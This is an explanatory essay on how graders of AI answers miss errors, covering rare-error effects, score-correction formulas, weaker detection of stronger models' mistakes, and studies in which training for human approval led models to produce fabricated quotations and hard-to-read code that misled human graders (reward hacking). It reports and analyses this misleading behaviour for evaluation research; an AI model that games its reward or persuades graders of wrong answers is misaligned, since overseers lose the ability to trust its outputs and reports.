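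### When errors become rare

People also miss a larger share of things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's regular workload over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during regular screening.

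When cancer was rare, the detection rate for the same targets fell from 88% to 70%. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms, 20% compared with 27%, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pattern resembles the step from A to B, with a higher acceptance rate and a lower detection rate. It suggests that experts change how much evidence they require before calling something abnormal. The two settings also differed in other ways, since one was real clinical work and the other was an experiment the radiologists knew about, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

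The same thing can happen to people who check a machine's output. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images where a mock model had drawn boxes around its suggestions. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but were more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter.

Adding more graders doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. When the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is wrong even more often. The paper also reports a partial remedy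 from a separate field experiment on a medical labelling platform. Workers who got feedback on images with known answers missed fewer rare cases when half of those images were positive than when 20% were. An evaluation could do something similar by mixing answers with known errors into the graders' work.

These are visual tasks, so the results may not apply to an expert who reads a proof line by line. A model grader that marks each answer separately can't get used to seeing correct ones, but what it is told can still affect how it checks. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. When the prompt said the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt stated the true rate.

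### A biased score and an overconfident evaluator

A score can be biased without misleading anyone. An evaluator who knows that the grader's rates for model B are 95% and 17% can solve the score formula for the true accuracy:

*b* = (reported score + *q* − 1) ÷ (*p* + *q* − 1).

For B, this gives (0.926 + 0.17 − 1) ÷ 0.12 = 0.80, the right answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

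An evaluator is overconfident, by contrast, when they think the score is more accurate than it is. Suppose someone tests B on 1,000 questions and reports 92.6%, plus or minus 1.6 points, when the true accuracy is 80%. The margin accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, but not for the grader's mistakes. With 100,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 0.16 points around the same wrong number, making the evaluator more certain but no more accurate. An evaluator can also be overconfident when the score is unbiased. At a true accuracy of about 94%, the errors of B's grader happen to cancel, but an evaluator who doesn't know that has no good reason to trust the score.

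When people say that the gap between confidence and correctness returns at the level of evaluations, they could mean either that the number an evaluation reports is biased or that the evaluator is overconfident about that number. Premises 1 to 3 affect the number through the detection rate. Because of premise 4, the evaluator can't tell how wrong the number is.

Correcting a score can also create false confidence if an evaluator measures a grader's rates on one model and reuses them for others. Correcting B's score with the rates measured on A, for example, would put B's true accuracy at 104%. Most failures are less obvious. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two model graders to mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology questions, the slope *p* + *q* − 1 for one of the graders was 0.09 on Gemma's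 answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With shared rates, one corrected comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

When the slope is small, even rates measured on the right model have to be estimated precisely. If the evaluator of B estimated the detection rate at 22% instead of 17%, the corrected accuracy would be 86%, and with an estimate of 12% it would be 66%. Working out how many expert-checked answers a more precise estimate requires is a separate problem, and it is hard when the grader is weaker than the model.

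Model graders can also be overconfident in individual verdicts. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that graders' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tries to improve confidence estimates with linear probes, which are simple statistical models that take a grader's internal activity as input. Better estimates would help with scores as well as verdicts. If a grader gives each answer a probability of being correct, and those probabilities are calibrated for the model it is grading, their average equals that model's true accuracy. But calibration across a mixture of models isn't enough, because a grader could overestimate the accuracy of strong models and underestimate that of weak ones and still be right on average.

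### What would refute each premise

The claim that graders rely partly on appearance (premise 1) is the easiest to test. An experimenter can rewrite answers in different styles without changing their substance and see whether the verdicts change. If they don't, the premise is false for that grader. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, lay readers' confidence did change. A program that checks formal proofs would, by construction, give the same verdicts.

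Premise 2, that the remaining errors show fewer signs, would be refuted if the same grader, without knowing which model wrote each answer, detected wrong answers from weaker and stronger models equally well. Each model's answers would have to include the same proportion of wrong ones. Otherwise, the grader might miss a stronger model's errors because they are rare rather than because they are hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues gave their graders four correct and four incorrect answers per problem and model where they could. The premise would also fail if stronger models flagged their doubtful answers, because their remaining errors would then show more signs than before, however polished the reasoning.

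Testing the claim that graders improve too slowly (premise 3) requires a comparison over time. Half of that comparison is running successive graders on a fixed set of known errors. Litvak (2026) published such a set in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

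A fixed set shows how fast graders are improving, but not whether models' own errors are getting harder to detect at the same time. Measuring that requires each generation of graders to mark the models of its own generation. If the detection rate held steady across several generations, premise 3 would be false even if errors were getting subtler. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, found that Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three graders it compared, could not identify errors in the answers of the two stronger models. Because this result covers a single moment, it shows what happens when a grader falls behind, but not whether graders in general are falling behind.

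Premise 4, that nothing independent corrects the result, is true of some evaluations and false of others, depending on what evaluators do. It is false where someone checks a random sample of each new model's answers against ground truth and adjusts the score. It is also false, after a delay, where mistakes have consequences that people notice, as when accepted code crashes. Where neither happens, even an excellent result carries little information. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model grader that monitored AI agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If such a grader reports almost no errors, and nobody has independent human data on what it misses, the true error rate is unknown.

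## Whether stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

### Why the visible errors disappear first

Developers mostly fix the errors that someone notices, so a grader's detection rate can fall substantially over several releases, even if nobody trains a model to persuade.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a large test. Half are obvious errors, such as contradictions, and a grader detects 90% of them. The other half are subtle errors, such as forgotten cases, and the grader detects 20%. Before each new release, the developer corrects 80% of the errors the grader detected and introduces no new ones.

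| Release | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Detection rate | Errors the grader misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0 | 50.0 | 55.0% | 45.0 |
| Second | 14.0 | 42.0 | 37.5% | 35.0 |
| Third | 3.9 | 35.3 | 27.0% | 28.6 |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 29.6 | 22.5% | 23.8 |

The detection rate falls towards 20%, the rate for subtle errors, because almost all the remaining errors are subtle. The number of missed errors also falls, so users are no worse off.

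The strength of this effect depends on how the developer finds errors. A developer who reads answers and fixes what looks wrong will miss the convincing errors, while one who compares answers with an answer key will find obvious and convincing errors equally easily. If the second developer then corrected half of each kind, the detection rate would stay at 55%. Developers do train models this way on mathematics and code, where a program can check the results. So if detection falls in mathematics as well, selection by what people notice is unlikely to be the whole cause. Another possible cause is that obvious errors are the easiest for a better model to avoid. A model that no longer miscalculates or contradicts itself fails mainly when it misunderstands something, and an argument built on a misunderstanding can still be clear and consistent.

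### From no answer to a wrong answer

The easiest failure to detect is a reply that doesn't answer the question. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tracked such replies across 32 models that OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience collaboration released between 2020 and 2023. (The lead author, Lexin Zhou, is not the Yefan Zhou who led *Variation in Verification*.) The researchers gave the models sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as adjusting a conference schedule. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant ones, where "avoidant" covers refusals, evasions and text that makes no sense as an answer.

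Larger models, and models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, were correct more often. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The models got hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, but they did not avoid them much more often.

A change like this can do more harm than selection. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a new model answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. If a grader recognises every non-answer but detects only half of the wrong answers, the undetected errors rise from 10 to 17.5. The new model is right more often, but it also gives wrong answers to some questions the old model avoided, and the grader can miss those.

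The team also recruited people online, mostly non-experts, to judge the responses. These people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which the models rarely erred and people rarely overlooked an error. Checking a proposed anagram takes no special knowledge, since one only has to compare the letters.

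Much of the oldest models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so the warning sign that later models lost was partly a by-product of incompetence rather than caution. All of the models studied are now obsolete, and the study left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer systems, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these examples as anecdotal.

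### The same graders on weaker and stronger models

A fair test of premise 2 has to give the same grader wrong answers to the same problems from both weaker and stronger models. Zhou and colleagues came close to this in *Variation in Verification*. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models ranging in size from 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both a solver and a grader. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The graders received a problem and one solution, without a reference answer, then wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict.

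Strong models get few easy problems wrong, so their errors are mostly on hard problems, while weak models make errors on problems of every kind. To keep this difference from distorting the comparison, the team measured detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They randomly drew one wrong answer per problem from each model and averaged the results over eight draws.

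In all three subject areas, nearly all graders detected a smaller share of wrong answers as the solvers became stronger. One of the largest graders, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Graders accepted a slightly larger share of correct answers as solvers improved, but that share was already above 70% in most pairings. Alibaba developed both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, so shared mistakes may explain part of that grader's drop, but graders from other families showed the same trend.

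Problem difficulty doesn't explain the fall in detection either, since detection didn't consistently depend on it. Detection also fell as solvers got stronger under two other grading prompts, one of which told the grader to solve the problem first, and with a much larger grader, Qwen3-235B.

The effect matters to anyone who keeps only the answers a grader accepts. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the 27-billion version. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. GPT-4o could remove many of the smaller model's extra errors because they were the kind it could detect.

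These results have limits besides the age of the models. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so a grader that rejects it for faulty reasoning is scored as wrong. The comparison also includes only problems that every model sometimes fails, which excludes those the strongest models always solve.

### What gives a weak model away

In one of the problems, Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36). The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

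Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, including the one that gives an odd sum, but then added them all together and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and calculated the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2, and the rest of its solution followed logically from that omission to the answer 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even, although it had solved the same problem correctly when grading Llama's attempt.

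Zhou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 98,782 wrong solutions. They used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for three kinds of surface error: contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. The share of wrong solutions with such errors declined as the solvers became more capable.

This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is a model grader. If fluent writing makes contradictions harder for it to detect, it will find fewer of them in stronger models' work even if there are just as many. Missing final answers are a safer measure because identifying them requires little judgement. The result is also a correlation across 15 models, so it doesn't establish how much of the fall in detection is caused by the loss of surface errors.

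More recent data on much stronger models suggest the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) reports the results of 18 models on elementary questions. A language model labeled the causes of the wrong answers and attributed 132 failures to slips in simple text procedures, such as editing a string of letters. The smallest models made 111 of these errors. In 42 of the 132, the tested model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one, which a reader can catch without knowing the answer.

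### Whether better graders keep up

Most automatic graders are language models too, so they might improve as fast as the models they grade. In *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more problems were generally better graders, as measured by balanced accuracy. On problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, the correlation between solving and grading skill was above 0.9.

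A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, though, not how steep the line is. In mathematics, a model that solved about half of the medium problems reached a balanced accuracy of around 70% in grading, while Qwen3-32B, which solved about 80%, reached around 75%. Solving about 30 percentage points more of the problems therefore went with an increase of about 5 points in balanced accuracy.

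On hard problems, where the models succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%, and in the other two subjects better solvers were hardly better graders. Near the easier end of that range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but they graded equally well. On the easiest problems, graders could no longer be distinguished by solving skill. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

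Graders struggle with hard problems partly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random one back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o got 1/5 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's own working contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

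On multiple-choice questions, a grader that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss. If there are three options and the grader always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is then (0% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 25%.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, as graders. GPT-4o was better at detecting errors, but its advantage shrank as the solvers became stronger and their errors became harder to detect.

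Some ways of grading do raise detection. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each verdict still detected fewer errors from stronger solvers, but the decline was less steep. Naik and colleagues found that one prompt, GIMO, brought missed errors in proofs close to zero for most models. A grader that rejects nearly every proof would also miss few errors, so they also counted how often graders identified the actual error. With the strictest prompt, Extreme Skeptic, graders did so in 108 of 140 cases. Naik and colleagues concluded that even small open models can find errors reliably when given a varied set of prompts. Some of the low detection rates in other experiments may therefore partly reflect how researchers used the graders, not just the graders' ability.

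*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders used in training, also gives some reason for optimism. On hard items, general-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy, but the best systems lost only 8. These experiments don't settle premise 3, because they compare graders and solvers at roughly one point in time.

### Tests on newer models

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared three small open models with four stronger ones: Grok-4, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge. Three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged each answer, first on its own and then with the answering model's explanation.

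The researchers wanted to measure how much the explanations helped without rewarding a rater that simply trusts a good model. They divided the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first verdict was right. For each group, they calculated the share of verdicts that were correct after the rater saw the explanation, then averaged the four shares to get the score. A rater that accepts every answer gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, so it scores 0.5.

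On all five benchmarks, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because raters caught wrong answers less often when a stronger model had explained them. The model's strength made little difference when raters had already recognised a right answer as right.

This result agrees with the earlier experiment but is weaker evidence in one respect, because Zhu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to problems that every model got wrong and accounted for difficulty only through the rater's first verdict. A model that is right on 95% of 200 questions also gives only ten wrong answers to split between two groups, so a few odd cases or a mistake in the answer key could change its score noticeably.

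The human evidence in the same paper comes from only 19 undergraduates and 40 competition-style mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The study is too small to show that explanations do harm, but it gives no sign that they helped. The students had to pass a mathematics test to take part and could often check the answers themselves.

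Zhu and colleagues also tried to restore the missing signs of error by having the explanations that a model was least confident about rewritten to sound uncertain. This usually improved the score by less than 0.02, and hedging every explanation, or none, often worked at least as well. In a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, wording that matched the model's confidence helped people. But that study used human readers and other models, and its method depended on the models' confidence being informative, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that their models' confidence often didn't indicate when they were wrong. Adding new information helped more. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics when the rewritten explanation pointed out disagreements with the model's other attempts, and by 0.03 to 0.09 on factual questions when it included the results of a separate fact-check.

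*HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well three model graders could detect fabricated references from several sources. All three did worst on 90 plausible references generated by GPT-5.1, catching between 66% and 73% of them, compared with at least 92% of the references designed as adversarial tricks. However, this compares different ways of producing false citations, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model's fabrications are harder to detect than a weaker one's.

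*VerifierBench* (2026) found the opposite kind of mistake when it asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. The models' programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Even the verdicts from the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, were far from perfect agreement with ground truth. On one kind of task, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted no adversarial solutions but only 23% of valid ones. An evaluator who relied on such programs would usually underestimate a good model's score.

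The difference probably has much to do with the grading method. A program checks for particular evidence, however persuasive the explanation, so it is likely to fail a valid solution that its author didn't anticipate. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that language models which read and judge answers tend to accept them. On one mathematics benchmark, such a grader produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (correct answers rejected). AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. In one test, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, which were artificially corrupted versions of correct ones, and rejected 39.2% of correct answers. Premise 2 is therefore a bigger threat to evaluations that depend on reading answers than to those that depend on running a check.

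### Errors that almost anyone could catch

Strong models also still get some questions wrong that most people get right. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 elementary questions, more than half of which include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with small changes such as different names or layouts. In every family, at least three out of four people solved the original question, typically in about a minute and without any tools.

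Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on one try, at least once in four tries, and four times on each of the four versions, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
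| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position, direction or path, or a miscount. More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42.4 points to its strict score in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only 3.1 points in vision.

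People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation, and models showed the reverse pattern. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A human grader therefore has an advantage where these models are weakest, and premise 2 is false if it means that all of a strong model's remaining errors are subtle.

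In these cases, however, a grader can't detect the error without looking at the picture, because the answer "4" reads the same whether the correct number is 4 or 5. A grader who glanced at the image without recounting could also easily miss small errors, and 173 of the 303 counting failures were near misses.

The results also don't show what share of all errors people could catch. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had fooled at least one model while the questions were being developed, and removed those that fewer than three out of four people could solve. The test therefore selects for errors that people can catch, whereas ordinary model development selects against them. It measures how often models fail on these questions, not whether graders would notice the failures without the reference answers.

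Asking a model the same question again is a common way to look for errors, because if its answers differ, at least one must be wrong. The table suggests that this works poorly for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries and failed all four tries 2.1% of the time, so when it got a question wrong, it would almost always get it wrong three more times. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would do so about half the time. The pattern is not steady, since GPT-6.2 Sol, the second-best model, would do so only about 60% of the time. Repeated failures can also involve different wrong answers, which would still reveal an error.

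How often models expressed doubt depended more on the developer than on the strength of the model. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, although OpenAI's best model made the fewest errors. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so their results don't show whether the hedging would help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

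Even on questions this easy, a person who disagrees with the model is often wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy. If such a person graded 1,000 answers from GPT-6.2 Astra by solving each question and comparing, and their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would disagree with about 90 of its 978 correct answers and about 20 of its 22 wrong ones. They would then have to recheck about 110 answers to find those 20 errors.

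## Whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

If developers fix only the errors people notice, the share of errors that graders catch can fall even though no wrong answer has become more persuasive. Training for approval, as in RLHF, could do more harm by making wrong answers more persuasive. Wen and colleagues tested this on human graders and reported a large effect, but Chandna and colleagues later found serious faults in the training behind that result.

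### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an answer. True correctness is what the developer wants, but establishing it takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. Human approval is the judgment of an ordinary grader with limited time. The training reward is a proxy for human approval that a computer can calculate for every answer. It usually comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict people's choices.

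Training rewards the model only for approval, which is a proxy for correctness, so the model learns to write more of whatever gets approved. Its answers become more correct only if correct answers get more approval and the model can find them.

Some ways of raising the proxy score are easy for people to notice. Wen and colleagues mention a summariser that was trained to maximise a standard automatic score and ended up writing barely readable summaries. The problem is more serious when answers that score well on the proxy also persuade people. This is plausible because a reward model learns from human ratings and picks up the raters' weaknesses, such as a preference for assertive or long-winded answers.

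An invented example shows how approval can rise without correctness. Suppose a model answers questions with two options and can argue for either in a plain or polished style. People approve 80% of right answers when they are polished and 60% when they are plain. For wrong answers, the rates are 70% and 40%. Before training, the model is right half the time, and it polishes half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The reward model predicts people's approval perfectly, so training teaches the model to polish everything. Whether the model also learns to choose the right answer more often depends on whether it can work out which answer is right.

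| | Before training | After training, if the model can only guess | After training, if it learns to answer half of the questions it used to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Answers people approve | 62.5% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approve | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers | 27.5 | 35 | 17.5 |

If the model can only guess, training raises approval by 12.5 points but leaves correctness unchanged, even though people prefer right answers to wrong ones in both styles. If the model can also learn to answer correctly, its wrong answers are just as persuasive, but it gives half as many, and people approve fewer wrong answers than before training.

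### An experiment with human graders

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. For question answering, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept only the right option and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

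They started from two small and now very old models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for question answering and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. For question answering, they tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts about answers and arguments of the same kind, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. They therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this proxy and human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

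Thirty-five native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, graded the question answering. Ten university students with experience in Python graded the programs. For 250 questions per task, the graders judged answers from both the starting model and the trained one, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own inputs. They rated their confidence that each answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They were paid more for correct verdicts.

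| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that graders accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. A developer relying on these graders would have reported an improvement of 6 to 14 points, nearly all of which came from grader bias. The detection rate fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward, from 53% to 30% with the general one, and from 70% to 52% in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both models got wrong, so the drop can't be due to the trained model's errors being on harder questions.

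The question-answering graders were poor from the start. Their verdicts on the starting model were right 57% to 59% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their accuracy fell below 50%. They also had only three minutes for a passage that most people would need more than ten minutes to read.

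The table also shows which kind of mistake grew. If people had only accepted more wrong answers, approval and wrong verdicts would have risen by the same amount. In programming, the two rose almost equally, by 14.3 and 14.4 points. With the task-specific reward, wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. Assuming that correctness stayed the same, people accepted about 11 more wrong answers and rejected about 5 more right ones per hundred answers judged, so training with this reward made the arguments for both right and wrong answers harder to judge.

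Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Graders used the full three minutes per answer for both question-answering models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of graders in question answering and for 90% in programming. The programming result comes from ten people, though, and is barely statistically significant.

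Graders' confidence in wrong answers also changed. In question answering, they more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. In programming, they mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. The payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, so these figures are not reliable as probabilities.

### How the wrong answers misled people

Wen and colleagues compared the written reasons graders gave for their verdicts on the two models. Both models made up evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. When the trained model argued for a wrong answer about open-access journals, it produced what looked like quotations, with figures for the economic benefits of open access. One grader agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics".

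The starting model sometimes defended one option at first and the other by the end. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong choice, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. *Variation in Verification* also found that contradictions were rarer in stronger models' wrong answers, so training for approval and growing ability may remove some of the same signs of error.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while the trained model's could pass every test the grader tried. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so graders had to rely more on tests. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 33%. Graders found the fault in the starting model's program because its structure was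 clear, but they accepted the trained model's program.

To test whether the flawed rewards caused the harm, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted grew much less than it had under the proxies. In question answering, the reward did not depend on the arguments, and graders often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". In programming, graders became more confident and better calibrated. The harm therefore seems to come from what the developer rewards, and a developer who can reward correctness directly avoids most of it.

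Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors without relying on people, by probing the model's internal activity. An earlier probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The same approach was not much better than guessing at detecting the errors of the model trained for approval.

### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on this work. When they reran the question-answering experiment with the original code, they got a similar pattern, with the proxy reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

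The training code turned out to cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o's answer was no in 86% to 88% of cases. This estimate comes from a model grader, but it is fairly credible because GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

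Both reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. The trained model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it. This corresponds to the case in the invented example above where the model can only guess.

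Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this, which is nearly true. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. A reader could hardly have worked out from the table what happened.

They then fixed the experiment for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward rose along with accuracy, so what they call reward hacking, where the proxy rises while correctness falls, had disappeared.

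In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the reasoning but brought back the shortened and missing stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the model needed the stories to learn anything useful. But accuracy no longer fell as the proxy rose, so there was no reward hacking by their definition here either. Their summary attributes the earlier reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, yet this run suggests that the older model or the lack of reasoning also played a part. Because their definition requires accuracy to fall, it also excludes a model that stays at chance while its arguments grow more persuasive, even though such a model would mislead people in the way that Wen and colleagues describe.

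The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that graders found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model for this task, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also did not correct the setting that used the task-specific reward. Each corrected run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

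### Wen's reply and what survives

Jiaxin Wen, the original study's lead author, defended the setup as realistic. Shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and although the leading companies can afford to train on long texts, many others can't. Withholding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long article against every answer. Wen accepted that people could debate how "unintended" the misleading behaviour was, but maintained that the experiment illustrates it.

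The comparison with hurried people holds only partly. The human graders in the study had three minutes and the whole passage, so they could at least look for a quotation, whereas the reward model could check nothing. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research that Wen cited had other information for judging whether an argument was correct. They also say that any developer who found either fault in a commercial training run would treat it as a major bug.

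This criticism doesn't invalidate the human measurements. The faults affected how the models learned, but the graders had the full passage, and Wen and colleagues checked their verdicts against reliable answers. The graders accepted many more wrong answers after the models were trained. So a model trained on a reward that can't reflect whether its answers are true can learn to mislead people who have the means to check, even when those people weren't directly involved in the training.

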